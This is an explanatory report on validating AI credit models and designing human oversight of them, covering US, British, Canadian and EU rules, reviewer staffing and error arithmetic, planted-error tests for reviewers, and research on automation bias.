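A vendor may refuse to give the lender its code, training data or method. The agencies acknowledge this, but they still expect a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its accuracy. The lender could proceed as follows:

1. Before signing, ask for the vendor's validation reports and a description of the training data. Put the right to test the model, and to get notice of new versions, in the contract.
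2. Run the model on the lender's own past loans and compare its predictions with what happened. Use loans made after the vendor finished training, since the vendor may have trained the model on credit bureau data that includes older ones.
3. Check the results separately for groups that the vendor's data may have covered badly, such as farmers with seasonal incomes.
4. Compare the model with a scorecard built in-house, and change inputs one at a time to look for implausible effects.
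5. Record and justify any customisation, such as a different cut-off or an overlay.
6. Repeat the main tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

The second step is the most valuable because it requires only scores from the vendor. A vendor's accuracy figure applies to the population the vendor tested. If the vendor tested on salaried workers in large cities and the lender serves a farming region, the figure may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for the lender's customers.

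These tests can't show why the model fails, so the lender may have to choose between adjusting the output and dropping the product. If a vendor won't even describe its training data, the lender has a reason to choose another vendor.

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance from April 2011. The agencies kept the main parts of validation but now leave more to the banks.

The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, but the new definition covers only "complex" methods and leaves out deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The lender's three-input formula uses statistically estimated weights, so it probably isn't excluded as a deterministic rule, but a bank could argue that it is not complex. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year. KPMG notes in a client summary that the timing and scope of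 reviews may now vary with a model's risk.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a booklet from its examiners' handbook (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

According to an opinion article in American Banker, the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. This view has some merit, since a bank that avoids a good model may make worse loans.

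But the guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies have promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from it. If a bank skips a validation, its examiner may have little chance to warn it before the consequences are serious. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

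### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. A bank that asks a language model whether to lend to Applicant A therefore gets no direct guidance from SR 26-2, but the agencies still expect the bank's own risk management to cover the tool. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog post, warns that when a bank labels a tool "excluded", no other department may take charge of it.

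In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". A later OCC report repeated the promise, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

Bank supervisors have started asking about AI. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

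On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI products as well as future ones. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and how much it can do without a person, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Systems whose failure would have more serious consequences may need more independent validation.

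Examiners can use this to ask better questions, but it does not completely fill the gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It does recommend monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is good advice for a lender that uses a language model, because a model that summarises 9,990 of 10,000 loan files correctly could still invent a bankruptcy in the other ten.

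### The British and Canadian approaches

The Bank of England's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs and does not exclude AI. The Bank expects firms to consider a model's explainability and potential for bias when they judge its complexity. It also expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk, so there is someone to question when a validator's finding goes unanswered.

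Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. If a bank operates in the US, Britain and Canada and uses a language model to assess borrowers, the US guidance doesn't cover the model, but the British and Canadian definitions are broad enough to include it.

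All three regulators let banks adjust the work to the risk. Like the American guidance, SS1/23 and E-23 set out supervisory expectations and are not legislation, but only the American guidance includes a promise that departing from it will bring no criticism. A bank with one validation team would probably find it simplest to follow the stricter documents everywhere.

### Can validation replace explanation?

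In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators have focused too much on explanation and should make validation central. They point out that a misleading explanation can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, whereas validation deals directly with results. They classify AI systems by validity and explainability, and argue that a valid but opaque system, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool, can be worth using.

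They think developers should still provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant. They overstate how much validation the law already requires. They write that the Federal Reserve's guidance mandates testing, but the 2026 version sets no enforceable requirements.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's argument is weakest when conditions change in ways nobody tested. Suppose a region's main factory is about to close. In the lender's formula, 20 years in the same job lower the log-odds of default by 2.0, so the factory's longest-serving workers look like the safest borrowers in town. A validator who can read the formula can see the problem before anyone defaults. With the opaque network, the validator could simulate the closure, but only after thinking of it. Checking past accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the past loans include no such closure. Monitoring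 would eventually catch the error, but only after the lender had made some bad loans. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves leave open how far anyone can assess validity in changing systems.

Unlawful reasons are a separate problem because they can make a model more accurate. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of foreign-born and other borrowers, and 10% of the foreign-born borrowers default, compared with 8% of the others. A model that ignores birthplace, and has no other input that differs between the groups, predicts 9% for everyone, which is wrong by one percentage point for each group. A network that infers birthplace from other inputs predicts both rates correctly. Ordinary outcomes analysis would therefore favour the network, even if the law forbids the lender to use birthplace.

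A validator can catch this by testing matched pairs of applicants who differ only in birthplace and the inputs that reveal it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would count such a test as validation, since they want validators to examine fairness and legal compliance as well as accuracy. That is a reasonable answer, but the validator still has to suspect birthplace before testing for it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also concede that without an explanation, people cannot identify or challenge the source of a bias.

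Validation cannot show why the bank refused Applicant A's loan. Where the law entitles A to reasons, the lender must give them even if its network has passed every test. Validation is the better evidence that a model works across thousands of applicants, and a lender that can afford either validation or explanations, but not both, for an internal forecasting tool should probably choose validation.

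### Audits required by law

A bank's validators usually work for the bank. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires more independence. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

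The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might lose a discrimination case. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

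In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can conclude that its recruiters give the score no more weight than any other factor and publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether that conclusion is true.

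Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so the companies involved decided for themselves.

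The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

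The law made some bias figures public, but there is little evidence that it changed how employers hire. When a city relies on complaints, applicants need to know that a tool rejected them, and an employer that has published no notice is unlikely to tell them.

Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. There are few such companies, so the state should find it much easier than New York City did to identify who must be audited. Judging the quality of the audits will be harder, because an auditor of a frontier model has no equivalent of 2,000 past loans to check for the rare, severe failures that worry regulators most.

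## Appointing and equipping the human reviewer

Validators and auditors test a model on thousands of cases at once, so they are unlikely to notice that the missed payments in Applicant A's file belong to another customer. The loan officer who reviews individual outputs is responsible for catching such errors. The lender has to choose this person, train them, and give them authority over the result and enough time to review it.

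The EU AI Act's oversight rules will cover the lender's network from December 2027. EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions made without real human involvement, so the lender also needs to know how much involvement is enough.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. The vendor must design the network so that people can oversee it effectively, by building in oversight measures, specifying measures for the lender to carry out, or both. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable reviewers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests measures for each in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025).

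Item (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice faults. A loan officer might need to know that the network learned mostly from salaried borrowers and is less reliable for farmers. AESIA recommends testing staff after their training to check what they learned. Officers also need figures for the whole system, because an officer who sees one file at a time may not notice if the refusal rate jumps from 30% to 45% overnight.

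Item (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people using it. The lender could copy an old file, change its default probability from 34% to 8%, and see whether the officer objects. It would have to keep the altered result from reaching a customer. Such a test is more useful than an on-screen warning, because an officer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

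Item (c) is to interpret the output correctly. An officer should know, for instance, that 0.34 is the probability that A will default, not the share of the loan that the lender expects to lose. AESIA recommends explanations that start with the general and move to the specific, use language suited to the reader and include counterfactuals.

Item (d) is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software can include an override button, but the lender's procedures may discourage officers from using it. If officers need a manager's signature to disagree with the network but not to agree with it, most will learn to agree. Performance reviews can have the same effect, because the lender sees the loss when an officer overrides a refusal and the applicant defaults, but nobody finds out when an officer wrongly confirms a refusal. An officer who approves 40 people,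 each with a true default risk of 15%, should expect about six defaults, so a few bad loans are not evidence of bad judgment.

Item (e) is to intervene or stop the system, which must then halt "in a safe state". For the lender, a safe state could be a queue of applications awaiting manual assessment. Refusing all the applicants would not be safe for them. Stopping is harder to design for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's two running examples, because a patient may be in danger if the pump stops delivering insulin.

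### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a system compares 50,000 faces a day with a watch list and wrongly matches one in 10,000. It then produces five false matches a day. If one reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them, the deployer acts on a false match about every two days. If two reviewers must both confirm a match and they make mistakes independently, the figure falls to 1%, or one false match every 20 days. The improvement is smaller if both reviewers misjudge the same blurred photograph, and it could disappear if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it.

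EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, so the exception could matter a great deal.

### The deployer's duty to appoint someone suitable

Article 26 requires the lender to appoint competent, trained reviewers with authority and to support them, but leaves the lender free to organise its staff. An experienced loan officer who understands irregular incomes and credit reports is probably a better choice than a data scientist who has never assessed a loan, provided the officer also learns where the network fails.

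*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, examines common mistakes about reviewers. One mistake is to assume that reviewers have authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

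The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, but a private lender can borrow from it. An appointment letter for a loan officer might cover:

- the decisions the officer reviews, and the power to approve loans up to a stated amount against the network's advice
- the power to pause the whole system over a suspected fault, without reprisal
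- a maximum number of files per shift, with no other duties during review
- access to the original documents as well as the score
- the person who decides when reviewers disagree
- new training whenever the lender updates the network, since an update can make the old training obsolete

The EDPS also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks so that they do not start approving everything out of habit, and regularly testing how they decide without the system's help. It warns against using reviewers to compensate for a bad system, and says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

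### When a human's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company can avoid the article by involving a human in the decision, which makes it tempting to have someone approve whatever the computer recommends.

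The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score.

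The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could explain the score but would not have to if it had made no decision. A credit agency that scores applicants for the fictional lender could therefore have duties under Article 22 even though it never lends.

The judgment does not define "strongly". An agreement rate cannot by itself show how strongly an officer relies on a model, since a careful officer would agree with an excellent model nearly all the time. Better evidence would include files in which the officer checked a source document, asked the applicant a question or gave a reason that was not on the screen. As a precaution, and not as a legal interpretation, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

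The ride-hailing company Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. In a ruling the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola used in managing its drivers.

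The Uber ruling suggests that the lender could improve its review by having an officer telephone A before confirming the refusal. The officer would probably have learned within a minute that A had never missed a payment.

The EU may soon change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would, among other things, clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The amendments are part of the Digital Omnibus package, but are separate from the law in that package that delayed the AI Act's deadlines. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on data protection. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come.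 There is no sign that the EU had adopted the amendments by early December 2026, so lenders should keep following the existing article.

### The British test

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. They would cover the refusal of 9 March if A lived in Britain.

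The data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement requires a reviewer who:

- assesses the decision at a point when the review can still affect it
- can influence the outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
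- takes account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions with no human involvement. Designing the model does not count as human involvement in a decision either, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies for a loan.

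The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that employers often misjudged the role of their automated recruitment tools. Most said the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on green ones and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same hiring round can therefore include human decisions about some candidates and automated decisions about others.

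British law generally allows a lender to refuse applications automatically, with tighter limits when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases the lender can usually choose between involving a human in each decision and providing safeguards. Under these safeguards, the applicant receives information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this intervention, which happens after the decision at the applicant's request, from human involvement before the decision. The reviewer should see all the original data and any new evidence from the applicant. The lender must normally respond to a request within a month, or within three months if it is complex.

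All this guidance is provisional. The consultation on ICO (2026) closed on 29 May, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### How many reviewers the lender needs

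Suppose the lender receives 600 applications a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 60 hours. Three reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 24 hours, enough for 240 files. To finish all 600, they would have to cut the average review to 2.4 minutes. That is enough time to read the score and glance at the file, but probably not to trace a missed payment back to the right customer.

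The lender can estimate the staff it needs with

reviewers = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ (60 × hours of review per person)

If breaks, training and meetings leave each reviewer six hours for files, the lender needs ten people, each reviewing 60 files. If one file in ten is difficult and takes 25 minutes, and the others take six, the total is 79 hours and the lender needs 14 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

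Reviewing fewer files requires fewer people. The table assumes that the network refuses 30% of applicants, that 5% of those refused ask for a review, and that each review takes 30 minutes because of the new evidence.

| Design | Reviews per day | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers for every application | 1,200 | 120 | 20 |
| One reviewer for every application | 600 | 60 | 10 |
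| One reviewer for every refusal | 180 | 18 | 3 |
| A random 10% of applications | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| Refusals, at the applicant's request | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |

### Choosing a design

A random sample is good at revealing faults that affect many people. If a fault affects six of the day's 600 applications, a 10% sample has about a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and about a 96% chance over five days. But nine out of ten affected applicants still get no review. The lender can therefore use sampling to monitor the network, but not to show that a human took part in each decision.

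Another option is to review only borderline cases, such as those with a default probability between 15% and 25%. This puts reviewers' time where a small correction could change the result, but it assumes that borderline cases are the ones most likely to be wrong. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases to humans, because systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities. The mistake in A's case was in the data, and A's score of 34% was far above the cut-off, so a review of borderline cases would not have included A.

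The lender also has to decide when the officer sees the score. If the officer reads the file and writes down a judgment first, the score can't sway that judgment, and any disagreement is a reason to recheck both. However, this might take ten minutes instead of six, and no officer can weigh 400 inputs unaided. Showing the score first is faster and lets the officer concentrate on checking it, but the officer may look mainly for reasons to agree. A reasonable compromise is to hide the score in a random tenth of cases until the officer has recorded a view.

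A second reviewer is most useful when a mistake would be serious and the two can work separately. The EDPS recommends more than one independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and a set procedure for resolving disagreements. For ordinary consumer loans, doubling the cost of every review is hard to justify. A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful, since each may expect the other to catch mistakes. The lender could reserve second reviews for large loans and for cases where the first officer wants to override the network. But requiring them only for overrides would discourage officers from overriding, so the lender should also require them for some cases where the officer agrees with the network.

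Reviewing a decision before it takes effect protects people who would never complain. A loan applicant who is refused might lose a house purchase before a later review could correct the decision, and many refused applicants won't know they have grounds to object. Review afterwards makes more sense when waiting is dangerous. If a bank's software detects a likely theft, the bank should probably freeze the payment at once and have someone examine it within the hour. Reviews on request cost little and bring in evidence the first reviewer lacked, so a lender that reviews every refusal beforehand should still offer them.

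The fictional lender could sensibly review all 180 refusals before sending them, with the score hidden at first in 18. Hiding the scores adds 72 minutes, for a total of 19.2 hours. Reviewing a random 5% of the 420 approvals would take another 2.1 hours and could reveal loans that borrowers cannot afford. Most approvals would remain fully automated, so the lender would need an Article 22 exception for them in the EU, or would have to provide the required safeguards in Britain.

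This plan takes 21.3 hours a day, which four reviewers can manage with a little time to spare. If one is ill, the other three have only 18 hours, so they can skip the approvals that day and hold about a dozen refusals until the next morning, but they should not send those refusals out unreviewed.

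## Measuring whether reviewers catch the model's errors

The fictional lender now has four trained reviewers with authority to overrule its model, but it still doesn't know whether they make its decisions more accurate. Reviewers can correct the model's mistakes but can also reverse decisions that were right, so the lender has to count both.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those, leaving 60, but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors. After the review, the lender has 105 wrong decisions, five more than before.

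The general formula is

errors after review = E × (1 − c) + S × w

where E is the number of errors the model made, S is the number of sound decisions, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and w is the share of sound decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if w is below c × E ÷ S. In this example the break-even rate is 0.4 × 100 ÷ 900, or about 4.4%.

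The break-even rate falls quickly as the model improves:

| Model's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected by a reviewer who catches 40% | Break-even rate of wrongful reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2% |

A lender that buys a better model therefore needs more careful reviewers. A reviewer who wrongly reverses 2% of sound decisions would cut the second model's errors from 100 to 78 but raise the third model's from 20 to about 32.

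This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a model accuses 1,000 people of fraud, 100 of them falsely, and a reviewer clears 40 of those 100. If a false accusation does five times as much harm as a missed fraud, the reviewer could wrongly clear up to 200 of the 900 guilty people, or 22%, before the review did more harm than good. Someone with authority over the system has to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

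### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the model, because software can count overrides automatically. The reviewer in the first example overrode 85 decisions out of 1,000, a rate of 8.5%. Other reviewers could have the same rate and very different results:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Sound decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
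| Skilled | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| The reviewer above | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Choosing at random | about 9 | about 76 | about 167 |

For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. The lender could have a senior panel recheck all 85 overrides without telling the panel which answer came from the model. This takes far less work than rechecking 1,000 decisions, and it shows how many correct decisions the reviewer reversed.

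It doesn't reveal the errors the reviewer missed, which are among the 915 unchanged decisions. Later repayment records won't reveal wrongful refusals either. To find out what reviewers miss, the lender has to give them decisions it already knows are wrong.

### Planting test cases

A planted case is a file with a known right answer that the lender mixes into a reviewer's normal work. The lender could run a test like this:

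1. Collect old files on which several experienced officers have checked the original documents and agreed about the right decision.
2. Put a realistic error into some of them. For example, add another customer's missed payments, change the network's score or remove a payslip. Leave the other files alone.
3. Send both kinds to the reviewers among ordinary applications, and stop the results from reaching any customer.
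4. Record whether the reviewer changed the decision, as well as whether they noticed a problem.
5. Calculate c for each kind of error and w for the sound files, then compare w with the break-even rate.

The sound files are essential. In a test that contained only errors, a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

Small tests can mislead because their estimates are imprecise. If reviewers correct 20 of 50 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 28% and 54%. If they wrongly reverse 10 of 200 correct decisions, the true rate is probably between 2.7% and 9%. That range includes the break-even rate of 4.4%, so the lender would not know whether its review was helping. With 2,000 correct decisions and the same 5% result, the range would narrow to between 4.1% and 6%, so it makes sense to combine results from several reviewers over several months.

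Planted errors should also be rare, because people who expect an error in every third file will search harder than usual. If one file in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 60 files a day will see about three a week, or 50 in about 17 weeks. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are in them.

The test should include missing information as well as false information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. Litvak had made all seven of the errors that no system found by deleting something from a paper.

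Litvak's experiment gives lenders some reason to have several AI systems check files before their officers do, because the systems found partly different errors. However, Litvak did not measure false positives, so the experiment provides c but not w. If the systems also raised hundreds of false alarms, officers could waste time on them or start ignoring the warnings.

### How many planted errors professionals catch

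In the *EduPanel* experiment (July 2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

If every objection had reversed a rating, more than about 19% of the AI's ratings would have had to be wrong for this review to reduce errors (0.10 ÷ 0.54). But the experts seldom acted on their objections. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Measuring only whether the experts spotted the errors would have made this review look much more useful than it was.

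Doctors did no better in an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements, so people may not share the AI reviewers' particular difficulty with omissions.

Plans for human review sometimes assume much higher rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible mistakes in US food-aid payments and staff investigate them. The main scenario assumes staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. At 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the payment accuracy target through AI-flagged review alone, and 24 reached it with ordinary review added.

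The 80% figure could be realistic, because a flag shows the reviewer where to look and the doctors had no such help. But it is an assumption, and an agency could test it with a few hundred planted cases before spending money on the system.

### Showing reviewers how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it reaches its output. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

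The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. At the end of the first experiment, participants considered an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole country, had the same result.

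Participants saw the model's real formula, so an unfaithful explanation did not cause the result. The researchers suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice that the apartment was unusual. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't get the message. Among people who did get it, the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

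In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model. The formula did no detectable harm this time, perhaps because people had already looked closely at each apartment.

People who saw a readable formula with only two inputs were the best at predicting what the model would do, which is useful to a validator. But the lender shouldn't assume that an officer who understands its three-input formula will notice that Applicant A's missed payments belong to someone else. A warning that the name on the credit record doesn't quite match the application would probably help the officer more than showing the weights.

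### Reviewing discriminatory advice

Lawmakers also want reviewers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They then trained models to predict how these people had performed.

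Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the chosen person had performed well. One group received no AI advice. A second received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a generic model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate. They also showed the professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

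The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

The reviewers often went against the model, though. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Their choices still moved in the direction of the model's bias, and they overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, so an auditor who looked only at the 55% figure might overestimate their independence.

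HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a US experiment on the same question. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first on their own and then with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and memberships indicated their race. Participants' choices tended to reflect the bias in the suggestions.

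### When people and AI do better together

Results from experiments on a single task may not hold for other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples.

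Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

They illustrate this with one team's experiments, in which an AI system with 73% accuracy helped people with different tasks:

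| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Change in errors per 1,000 compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 170 fewer |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 40 more |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

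The team repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

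The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Both of the 2026 findings are exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without.

This is awkward for human oversight, because an organisation usually buys a model it expects to outperform its staff. Reviewers tended to make results worse when the model was better than they were.

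### What laboratory studies cannot show about trained staff

Most of these experiments gave people and the AI the same information. The Joint Research Centre did so to make the comparison fair. But a loan officer can call Applicant A or open the original credit record. An experiment that doesn't allow these checks can't measure how many errors they would help the officer catch.

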